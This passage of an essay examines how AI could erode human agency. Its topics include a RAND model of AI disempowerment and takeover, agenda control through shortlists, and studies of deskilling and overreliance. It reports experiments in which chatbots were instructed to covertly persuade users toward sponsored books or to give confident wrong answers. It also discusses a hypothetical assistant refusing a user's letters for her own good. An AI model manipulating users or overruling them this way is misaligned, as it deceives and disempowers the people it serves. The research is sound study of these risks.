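In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, include agenda control in a mathematical model of collective decisions. Their model is about "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. On a council of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

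Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways in which AI could reduce people's power over such decisions. The council can illustrate them:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part. If software replaces two councillors' work and the council abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power. If two of the five seats go to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but nine include at least one AI and only one is entirely human.
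- **AI agenda control:** all five councillors are human and all five vote, but an AI system determines which proposals they see.

The paper proposes three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. In a group of five, abolishing two seats reduces the size of the minimal coalitions from three to two. Giving those seats to AI keeps the size at three but changes who belongs to the coalitions. Agenda control is harder to detect, because an observer who counted only votes would find five people with as much power as before. She would have to count whoever selects the proposals as well.

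In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says such a change might even feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of task an AI handles. Override rates need careful interpretation, though, because people may rarely override an assistant that is usually right, and they cannot override an omission they don't know about.

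The model also has a formal end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, which means every decision needs the agreement of all its members and nobody else's. Three generals running a country together would fit this description, as would three AI systems, so whether people have lost power to AI depends on who is in the coalition. Moon and Boudreaux connect the end state with irreversibility, although whether people could regain control would also depend on their skills and institutions. The model offers a way to measure a loss of collective power, but it is not evidence that any government or company has lost it.

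### An assistant's shortlist

Mara makes her private decisions alone, so nobody can outvote her or take her seat. Agenda control is the only one of Moon and Boudreaux's mechanisms that could apply to her.

One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose Mara is considering three jobs and cares equally about pay, interest and living near her friends. Job A pays best, followed by B and then C. Job B is the most interesting, followed by C and then A. Job C is closest to her friends, followed by A and then B. If she compares two jobs at a time and keeps the one that is better on two of the three counts, she is in the same position as the council. An assistant that asks her about A and B before mentioning C will lead her to C, even if everything it tells her is true and it doesn't care where she works.

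People have always chosen from incomplete lists. Marketing researchers use the term "consideration set" for the few products a shopper seriously compares, which depend partly on what she remembers. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) proposes the term "generated set" for a list that an AI model draws up instead. A generated set may well be better than what the shopper would have remembered, so a shortlist alone does not prove harm.

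But a shortlist can mislead even when it contains the right answer. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models an AI shopping assistant that recommends two products, including the one that would suit the customer best. Comparing the two can still lead her to choose the worse one. So Mara may choose badly from her assistant's lists even though we have assumed that the assistant is accurate.

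People may also feel free when they have few options. In an experiment reported in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), participants who could choose between two actions felt more autonomous and found their task more meaningful than those who had only one. If two options are enough to make people feel more autonomous, that feeling is a poor guide to how many good options are missing.

### Nudges and hypernudges

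In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which influence people's choices by changing how options appear, without forbidding any of them or making them much more expensive. For example, a canteen can put fruit at eye level, or an employer can enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out. They argued that some arrangement is unavoidable, since the canteen has to put something at eye level. Mara's assistant similarly has to mention one job before another.

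In a 2017 article, the legal scholar Karen Yeung used "hypernudge" for a more powerful kind of nudge that depends on large amounts of data. A canteen shows everyone the same shelf and may leave the fruit in the same place for months. A hypernudging system can arrange the shelf differently for each customer, observe what she does and rearrange it at once. Customers then have no shared experience to discuss or challenge. Koralus had the same worry about personalised AI.

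Mara's assistant shares some of these features. It adapts to her, and nobody else sees its suggestions. But Yeung was concerned about the organisations that run such systems and their purposes. Mara's assistant serves no such organisation, so the comparison shows how easily it could influence her, not that anyone is using it to do so.

### An experiment with books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much the order and description of options affect people's choices. They asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Someone who chose at random would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent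 of the time.

| Type of promotion | Participants who chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine puts sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot puts them first but describes them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot does the same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
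| Chatbot tries to persuade people while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each person's accuracy score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. The accuracy figure is the average of these scores.

Persuasion had a large effect, while putting the sponsored books first had little. Telling people about the sponsorship did not reliably reduce the effect of persuasion. Participants who chose under persuasion were no more willing than the others to swap their book for a dollar. When they learned what had happened, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, but most of those who had wanted the book still wanted it.

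The result suggests that not every ranked list is a form of control, since people can apparently look past the top of a list when the descriptions are neutral. But the choice was a minor one, and the experiment tested order and persuasion, not the effect of leaving options out. The persuasive chatbots were also following instructions to favour certain books, which Mara's assistant never does.

### Recruiters and their filters

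Recruiters draw up shortlists with more serious consequences. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiters in the United States between September and December 2025. Most felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions, and one called herself "the deciding factor". Yet many used AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, or to summarise what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions.

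In some cases, AI also decided which applicants the recruiter saw. One recruiter said that she didn't need to double-check the applicants her system rejected. Another used an AI agent that approved 15 per cent of applicants, and she moved them on to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result, but she could do little for good candidates she never saw.

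The interviews can't show that anyone would have hired different people without AI. The participants were also a small share of the 560 people the researchers contacted on LinkedIn. However, *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. Without AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

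### When doing without is no longer an option

Many of the recruiters also felt they had little choice about using AI. Some had managers who told them to use it, and others feared falling behind their competitors. Applicants were using AI to send more applications, often for jobs that did not suit them, so recruiters turned to AI to filter the applications. Those filters gave applicants another reason to use AI.

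In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich called a situation like this a "radical monopoly". He meant that one type of product makes it impractical to meet a need any other way, whereas in an ordinary monopoly one brand dominates a market. His main example was the car. A driver in Los Angeles could choose among many makes, but the city had grown so spread out around cars that people could hardly get about on foot or by bicycle. More competition between car makers would not have made walking practical again.

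Illich's idea gives another reason to think that an extra option can hurt. A person may be free to ignore a new tool, but other people's use of it can destroy the alternative she preferred. Schmidt has argued that taking away an option people already have reduces their freedom more than never offering them an equivalent one. If so, we can't assume that every new product gives a society more choice overall.

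Recruitment is not yet a clear case of radical monopoly. The recruiters reported only marginal gains in efficiency, and some had begun to rely more on "gut instinct" because they no longer trusted polished applications. A small employer with a dozen applicants can still read every letter, but one with 5,000 probably can't, and a choice of ten competing filters would be little help to her.

Mara's assistant has no radical monopoly over her life, because she can switch it off without penalty. But that depends on what other people do as well as the assistant's design. If everyone in her town had one, the bus company might stop printing timetables and employers might accept applications only from assistants. She could still switch hers off, but she would be able to do less without it.

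## Challenge: what difficulty contributes and what happens when AI removes it

Mill compared judgement to a muscle because he thought people get better at hard things by doing them. Other writers make the separate claim that difficulty is also valuable for its own sake. A learner driver's hours in traffic matter because they make her a safe driver, and if a pill gave her the same skill, she would have little reason to regret skipping the lessons. But a climber who took a helicopter to the summit would miss the climb he came for, even if climbing could no longer make him fitter or more skilled.

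An assistant that removes a difficulty might leave someone less able, or it might take away something worth having even if she stays as able as before. Experiments can test whether people lose ability, but they can't settle whether overcoming a difficulty is valuable in itself.

### Achievements and games

In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford argues that people achieve something when they competently cause a result through a difficult process. She thinks difficulty depends on how much effort the process takes the person, so tying a shoelace may be an achievement for someone recovering from a stroke but not for his nurse. People cause a result competently if they understand well enough how their actions produce it. A thief who opens a safe by turning the dial at random for a week has worked hard, but he got in by luck. Bradford does not require the result to be worth anything.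 She thinks achievements are valuable largely because they exercise the will and reason.

By this standard, the letter of condolence was not Mara's achievement, because she put in almost no effort and had little idea how it was written. The bereaved family may still have found it more comforting than anything she would have written herself. When people do something for somebody else, the result usually matters more than their own achievement. A patient, for example, doesn't benefit when a surgeon makes an operation harder than necessary.

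John Danaher and Sven Nyholm applied the idea to jobs in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021). Ethicists had long discussed "responsibility gaps", in which a machine does harm and nobody seems to deserve the blame. Danaher and Nyholm pointed out that there can be a similar gap when a machine does good and nobody seems to deserve the credit. A radiologist who spends her days confirming what software has found may help more patients than ever but have less reason to be proud of it. They think achievement is only one source of meaning in work, so she may still value her colleagues and the good she does.

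She could also look for difficulty elsewhere, as many people do. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there, because without them there would be no game. So if machines remove the necessary obstacles, people can set up unnecessary ones. Chess computers have been stronger than the best human players for decades, and people still play because the rules forbid computer help. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) even found that professional Go players chose better moves after superhuman Go programs appeared, partly because they tried more new moves.

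Suits himself was not sure that games would be enough. His Grasshopper imagines a utopia where machines meet every need. People can still build houses or do science, but only as a game, since the machines could supply the house or the answer at once. The Grasshopper fears that most of them would decide such a life was not worth living. Games cannot replace every kind of difficulty, because their rules are only for the player's benefit. When a father sits up all night with a sick child, what he does matters to him because the child needs it, not because he wants an obstacle to overcome.

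### The stove and the radiator

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Albert Borgmann contrasted central heating with the wood stove it replaced. He called central heating a "device" because it supplies warmth from machinery hidden in the basement and requires no work from the household. Besides warmth, the stove gave the household a place to gather and each member a job, such as cutting wood or keeping the fire going. Borgmann called activities like these, or cooking a meal for friends, "focal practices" because they engage people's skill and attention and bring them together.

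Much of the effort that devices have removed was drudgery, and the people with the least say in the matter often did most of it. The stove was more pleasant for those who did not have to get up at five to light it. Borgmann wanted to keep devices but stop them from crowding out the practices people care about most. Central heating can support such a practice if it frees a family's evening for playing music.

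Borgmann gives a reason to ask what else Mara's meal planning used to involve. If she wandered through a market on Saturdays and rang her mother about a recipe, she has lost those activities as well as a chore. If she just stared into the fridge at seven o'clock, she has lost only the chore, and she can still cook the meal and invite people to eat it.

### Whether a benevolent AI should hold back

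Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, raised a harder question in his essay *Free to Optimize* (2009). Should an AI that is vastly more capable than people, and wishes them nothing but good, step into each person's life to make it go as well as possible? Yudkowsky thought this would leave people without control of their own lives, and compared it with law. People can plan under settled rules, even imperfect ones, because they know roughly what will follow from their actions, but they can't plan under a judge who decides every case as seems best at the time. He suggested that the AI might instead improve the rules of the world and leave people to make their own way under them.

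In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a world so advanced that machines could do everything better than people, including much of what people do in their free time. A drug could make a runner fit, and a machine might read bedtime stories more patiently than a parent. He argued that people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and absorbing activities. They could also adopt artificial purposes that require their own effort, as games do, and other purposes would come from their ties with others. For example, if a grandmother wants her grandchildren to learn to make her recipe by hand, a machine can't do it for them.

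There are clear limits to how much an AI should hold back. An AI that knew the cure for a child's disease should not withhold it so that a scientist can have the satisfaction of finding it. If Mara's assistant decided that writing her letters was bad for her and refused, it would be overruling her in the name of a better self, which Berlin warned against. The difficulty would also be a little artificial, since she would know that the assistant was keeping it there.

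It would be better if Mara set the rule herself. She could tell the assistant not to draft a personal letter until she had tried twice, much as a chess player puts away the computer during a game, and she could drop the rule on a bad day. But this only helps people who suspect they are losing something, and Mara has no such suspicion.

### How difficulty builds ability

The psychologist Robert Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice harder but improve learning. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* lists the main ones: spacing practice over time, mixing different kinds of problems, producing an answer before seeing it, and recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. These conditions often lower performance during practice. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who reread a passage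 remembered more of it five minutes later, but those who had tried to recall it remembered more after a week.

This makes it hard for people to judge their own learning. Rereading feels fluent, so students think they know the material. A chatbot's summary of a chapter may produce the same illusion, because the chatbot has selected and connected the ideas, which the student needed to practise doing. But Bjork thought only some kinds of difficulty helped. For example, a chemistry lecture in a language the student doesn't speak is hard to follow but doesn't help her learn chemistry.

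Difficulty affects motivation as well as memory. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht and his colleagues use the term "effort paradox" to describe how people avoid effort yet value things more because of it. For example, someone might take the lift at work but pay to run a marathon. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's *self-determination theory* offers one explanation. It holds that people need autonomy, closeness to others and competence, meaning a sense of being effective in what they do. Difficult but achievable tasks best satisfy the need for competence.

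Competence in this sense is a feeling, though, and a person can have it without the ability, as they would in Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine". The same is true of the sense of agency, which a person can have without the agency itself.

### Useful and useless friction

Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht (2026) brought these ideas together in *Against frictionless AI*. They define friction as the difficulty people experience in pursuing a goal, which often brings frustration and feedback about mistakes. They argue that some friction helps people learn, gives their work meaning and makes them more willing to persevere. In research they cite, people saw more purpose in pointless tasks once the tasks became harder. People also found prose they wrote alone more meaningful than prose they wrote with ChatGPT's help, and wanted as much money for their own mediocre version as for the more polished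 one.

They extend the argument to friendship. Loneliness is unpleasant, but it prompts people to ring a friend or accept an invitation. Friends then disagree with them, need things at awkward times and point out their mistakes. An AI companion may relieve loneliness without these difficulties, and so remove the reason to seek out friends.

The three psychologists raise the objection that their argument would also count against washing machines. They reply that benefits rise with friction up to a point and then fall, and that washing machines remove only useless friction, the tedious or insurmountable obstacles that teach people little. AI removes useful friction too, because it does intellectual work and can take someone from a first idea to a finished product with hardly any thought. They also think age and experience matter. A professional who has already learned to persevere can save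 time with AI, while a student may miss the struggle she would have learned from. They accept AI companions for isolated people, such as an 85-year-old widow without family or friends.

This position is sensible but hard to apply. If useless friction is friction with little benefit, we can identify it only after finding out what it does. Formatting a list of references may be merely tedious for a professor but teach a first-year student what a source is. The contrast with older technology is also overstated, because calculators and spellcheckers did intellectual work too. Zohar and colleagues make a stronger point when they stress how much of the process AI can remove. Their article is a short commentary and reports no new experiment, so the case that AI removes useful friction depends on studies of what people can do after using it.

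### Learning to program with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used it before. A randomly chosen half could consult an AI assistant that would write the whole solution if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

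The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and supported the research through its fellowship programme. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was large by either measure, and greatest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to the AI.

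The researchers watched recordings of the sessions to see how the programmers had used the assistant.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
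| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors (typically three, against one in the AI group) and had to resolve them. The table is consistent with this but can't prove it, because the groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own way of working. Those who asked for explanations may have been better learners to begin with.

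The randomised comparison between the two main groups is stronger evidence, though it covers a single hour. The researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could, which gave them little reason to learn. A programmer who expected to use Trio for years might have asked more questions. On the other hand, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and programmers often use AI agents that leave them even less of the work. People also seem to find it hard to ignore a shortcut. In one of the pilot studies, about a quarter of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, despite explicit warnings.

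### Accepting wrong answers

A person may not notice when her AI assistant is wrong if it can answer more questions than she can. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested this with puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In a famous one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

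In the first of three experiments, 359 people tried seven such puzzles, about a third of them without AI. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a confident explanation. People without AI got 46 per cent right. People with access to it got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they accepted its wrong answers about four times in five. People with access to AI were also more confident than those without it, at 77 per cent against 65, although about half of the answers the chatbot was set up to give were wrong. *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* suggests that people may become more confident because they take the ease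 of reading a fluent answer as a sign of their own understanding.

The later experiments added either a 30-second limit or payment for correct answers with immediate feedback. These changes affected how well people did overall, but their accuracy still rose and fell with the chatbot's. People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its errors, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

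Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They contrast it with ordinary offloading, such as using a calculator for a sum within a problem one is still thinking about. They describe AI as a "System 3" beside intuition and deliberation, and Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports their view that it now influences decisions as much as those two do. Seven puzzles can't establish that, and a wrong answer can't show how someone reached it, because they may have thought hard, remained unsure and decided to trust the chatbot.

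Trusting the chatbot may even have been reasonable, since people knew that chatbots were usually reliable on such questions and had no warning that this one would fail half the time. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is not always irrational, because deferring to a better judge can be the best policy. For Mara, whose assistant is accurate, deferring would nearly always be the better choice. The experiments give good evidence that people often fail to catch a confident error, but no evidence that AI had made them worse at catching it, because they did not test whether people reasoned worse afterwards.

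### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested people after taking the AI away. In their first experiment, 354 people worked on fractions online. Some were given an assistant that already had the answer to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People who had been given the assistant solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the others solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

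Part of that gap was probably an artifact of the study's design. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost many more of its weakest members.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. It was also larger, with 585 people in the final analysis. Those who had used AI solved 71 per cent of the problems, against 77 per cent for the others. This gap of 6 percentage points was smaller than the 17 points in the first experiment, but still statistically significant. The AI users also skipped more problems (10 per cent against 7), but that difference was not statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found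 larger differences among 168 people. Those who had used AI solved 76 per cent of the final questions and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent.

In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the comparison group, which had no AI. People who had access to AI but said they never used it solved 89 per cent, far more than the comparison group, although both had worked unaided. The two groups must have differed in some other way, such as ability or determination. The same may be true of those who asked for hints, so their result does not show that hints are harmless.

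The evidence that AI help lowered later scores is therefore fairly good, at least over a quarter of an hour, but the evidence that people gave up sooner is mixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels slower and harder. They also think people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments did not isolate either, and people may have been annoyed to lose the assistant. Their pay also did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping problems. The lower scores may be mostly due to missed practice, since one group had just worked through a dozen fractions and much of the other had not. Nobody knows whether the difference would have lasted until the next day.

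### Doctors who had used AI for months

An experienced professional has already practised, so the danger for her is losing a skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software that marks suspicious spots on the screen often helps doctors find more adenomas while it is on. In a Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1 per cent of patients with AI and 46.6 per cent without it.

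Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to AI in colonoscopies performed without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland did without AI, 795 in the three months before their clinics introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, a drop of about a fifth.

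If AI caused the fall, that matters to patients because a missed adenoma can become cancer. But the study was observational and didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without, and patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas to find. The margin of error is also wide, from a fall of 1.6 percentage points to one of 10.5.

A newer study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often they found at least one growth of five millimetres or more. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent while using it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved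 from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then dropped to 36.3 per cent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

The results conflict less directly than they seem to, because the doctors in Poland were still using AI on other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the doctors in Norway no longer had the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade when doctors go back to relying on their own eyes. Even a temporary loss, though, would affect patients examined on a day when the system is down.

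The Norwegian study has weaknesses too. It had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary gains from two years of experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The study also measured larger growths by eye, while the Polish study counted adenomas. Together, the two studies make a lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors seem less likely than the Polish figures alone did, but they don't rule it out. They also show that trainees can perform better with AI for months without clearly learning to do better alone.

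### When AI help teaches

AI can also make people better at working alone. Gregory Kestin and colleagues, in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (2025), had 194 physics students at Harvard learn one topic from an AI tutor and another in a well-run class. The students learned more from the tutor, in less time. The researchers had instructed it to take students through one step at a time instead of giving them the solution. As Liu and colleagues report, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that school pupils who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version designed as a tutor partly prevented the harm.

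These results suggest that what the AI leaves for the learner to do matters more than whether she uses AI. An AI tutor can explain what a fraction is and still let her add two of them. Most people use general assistants, though, and have to decide to ask for less help than they could get. A student with an exam next week has a reason to do so, but Mara has little reason to, as does someone who only needs a finished document by five o'clock.

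### Writing and calculators

Every generation seems to fear that a new tool will make people stupid. Andy Clark compared fears about AI with a complaint about writing made by an Egyptian king in a story Socrates tells in the *Phaedrus*. An essay in The Baffler quotes the king's prediction that people who relied on writing would "appear to be omniscient" while knowing almost nothing, and applies it to AI. The king greatly exaggerated the danger of writing. We know about his complaint because Plato wrote it down, and writing lets readers study and criticise arguments far too long for most people to memorise.

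The king was partly right about memory. In *The Singer of Tales* (1960), Albert Lord described singers in Yugoslavia who could compose epics of thousands of lines as they performed, and argued that they lost the art once they came to think of a song as a fixed text. Few people would give up literacy to recover it. Sharma and colleagues allow for deskilling like this, which does not disempower people.

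Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies and found that most pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons did at least as well on paper as those who didn't. The exception was children of about nine or ten, whose basic skills seemed to suffer from sustained use, which fits the view of Zohar and colleagues that timing matters. The general fear of calculators proved wrong, apparently because schools kept teaching arithmetic and often set tests without calculators, so pupils still practised.

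These precedents are good reason to doubt predictions of a general mental decline. They are less reassuring about AI, because writing and calculators left people to do the next step themselves. A pupil with a calculator still has to decide whether to multiply or divide, and a reader still has to judge whether the book is right. A general assistant can also choose the calculation, judge the book and write the essay about it. If someone moves on to a harder task, the assistant can usually help with that too.

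### Harder tasks or fewer

Still, many people do seem to move on to new challenges. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. Forty-five per cent said they did familiar work faster, and 36.9 per cent described work that had been beyond their reach. Another 12.4 per cent described new kinds of work, mainly building and directing AI agents. Some said they had learned new skills. If these reports are right, AI replaced some of the developers' old challenges with harder ones, as optimists expect.

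But a harder product does not always mean a harder task. A developer who builds an app in a language he has never used has made something that was once beyond him, but he may have spent weeks learning how it works or just typed three sentences. Either way, he would truthfully say in a survey that AI had extended his reach. He meets Bradford's condition of competent causation only in the first case, because only then does he understand how he got the result. The survey also relied on self-reports and was done at a company that sells AI tools to programmers.

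To tell whether challenges have moved or disappeared, researchers would have to follow people for a year or more, randomly assigning some of them to get AI later than others. They would record what people did with the time they saved, then test everyone, with no AI available, on the skills they used to practise and the new work they said they had taken up. If the challenges had moved, people who got AI earlier might do worse at their old tasks, but they should do better than the later group at the new ones. They should also be able to explain why their new work succeeded and find a mistake planted in it. If the challenges had disappeared, their old skills would decline and nothing else would improve.

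Most experiments so far have tested only the old skills, and by that measure any move to harder work would look like a loss. But if we tested only what people produce with AI, we would mistake lost skills for progress. To judge Mara's case, we would need to know how she has spent her spare hours. She has exchanged one difficulty for another that she prefers if she spent them learning the cello, badly at first, but not if she asked the assistant how to fill them and took up whatever was easiest.

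## Imagination: picturing a life other than the one on offer

Before Mara can spend her spare hours playing the cello, she has to think of it as something she might do. Practical imagination is the ability to picture actions and ways of living that one might take up. It differs from artistic creativity, since a novelist may describe life in a convent without considering becoming a nun, and a clerk who has never written a line may picture himself working four days a week. It also differs from fantasy. A man of fifty who pictures himself coaching the local under-tens may be wondering how to go about it, but he isn't when he daydreams about scoring in a cup final.

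In *The Compatibilist Imagination*, an interview with Marshall, the philosopher Amy Kind says that people move easily between imagining that departs from the facts and imagining that teaches them something about the world. She also considers imagination a skill that people can improve with practice. If so, it may weaken without practice, though not every skill does.

Smith (2010), in *Practical Imagination and its Limits*, points out that "option" can mean either an action that is physically open to someone or one that she does or could deliberate about. A commuter waiting for a train could walk to the sea or put his flat up for sale, but neither crosses his mind. Smith argues that people's values and aims explain only part of this gap between what they could do and what they consider. He thinks practical imagination explains most of it, and that this imagination depends heavily on the story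 people tell about who they are. A farmer's son may never have considered leaving the farm because his story doesn't include leaving. In Smith's second sense, a job that Mara could easily get is not an option for her if she can't think of it as something she might do.

### Deliberation as rehearsal

The American philosopher John Dewey thought imagination was central to ordinary decisions. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he called deliberation "a dramatic rehearsal (in imagination) of various competing possible lines of action". It starts when habits and impulses conflict, so that a person can't just carry on. She tries out each course in her head, where she can still take it back, and notices what gets in the way. Suppose a teacher is thinking of moving to the coast. She pictures the walk to school along the seafront, the winter evenings, and telling her mother, and she keeps getting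 stuck on the last.

Later in *Human Nature and Conduct*, Dewey denied that deliberation means calculating which action is most advantageous. The teacher has several wants that she can't satisfy together, and she learns what each involves by following it in her imagination. Dewey thought her choice is reasonable if it does some justice to all of them, and unreasonable if one attractive picture crowds out the others.

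An AI assistant could spoil this process. A reply within seconds may end the hesitation before the rehearsal begins, and a vivid description of one future may crowd out the others, as a passion does. But Dewey also thought that people who deliberate well go wrong only for lack of data. An accurate assistant can improve the teacher's rehearsal by telling her what rents are like and how many shops close in November.

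One objection is that imagination is a poor guide anyway. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date more accurately when they knew only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting the man than when they had his photograph and profile. So Mara may be right to trust her assistant's forecasts over her own daydreams.

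Vogt (2026), in *Deliberative Imagination*, accepts that imagination can mislead, but replies that it often only needs to be good enough. For example, people can imagine fairly well whether they will manage the stairs to the seventh floor. She thinks people use imagination not only to test whether they will like an option, but also to prepare for what is coming and to understand their present situation, as when someone wonders how her behaviour looked to a friend and whether she owes an apology. The teacher learned from her rehearsal that her mother was the difficulty. She would not have learned that from a forecast that she would enjoy the coast seven out of ten, even if it was correct.

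### Pictures of oneself

Catriona Mackenzie connected imagination with autonomy in her essay *Imagining oneself otherwise* (2005, first published in 2000). She argued that people define themselves partly by picturing themselves living differently, and that they can learn what they care about from how they respond emotionally to these pictures.

But she did not think imagination always frees people. They can deceive themselves, like a man who imagines life as a doctor and pictures the grateful patients but not the night shifts. They also take many of their pictures from the culture around them. If that culture mostly shows powerful women as cold and lonely, a girl may feel dread whenever she pictures herself running a hospital. So even before Mara had an assistant, what she imagined was not purely her own.

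Mackenzie and Scully (2007), in *Moral imagination, disability and embodiment*, describe another limit. They think there are barriers to judging the quality of a disabled person's life by imagining yourself in her place, though people often assume they can do this with enough information. For example, a sighted man who wears a blindfold for an hour learns something about suddenly losing his sight but little about having been blind for thirty years, so he would do better to ask a blind person.

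The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists imagination among ten central human capabilities that she thinks a just society must secure for everyone. She groups it with the senses and thought, focusing mainly on education and on artistic and religious expression. Planning a life falls under a separate entry, practical reason. She wants adults to be able to do these things, whether or not they choose to, just as a person who fasts, unlike one who has no food, could still eat. On this view, Mara loses nothing essential by leaving her imagination idle, provided she could still use it. Nussbaum is stricter about children, who may need to exercise a capability in order to have it as adults, so a twelve-year-old who asks an assistant every Saturday what to do should worry us more than Mara does.

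### Who gets to practise

Sociologists have also treated imagination as part of agency. In *What Is Agency?* (1998), Emirbayer and Mische divided agency into three elements: drawing on habits from the past, imagining alternative futures (the "projective" element), and judging what present circumstances allow. A nurse on a badly run ward knows the routine, pictures a different one and decides whether this is the month to propose it. Bazzani considers the projective element a precondition of agency and complains that researchers often disregard it. None of the six assistant behaviours that HumanAgencyBench tests is directly about helping people think of alternatives for themselves.

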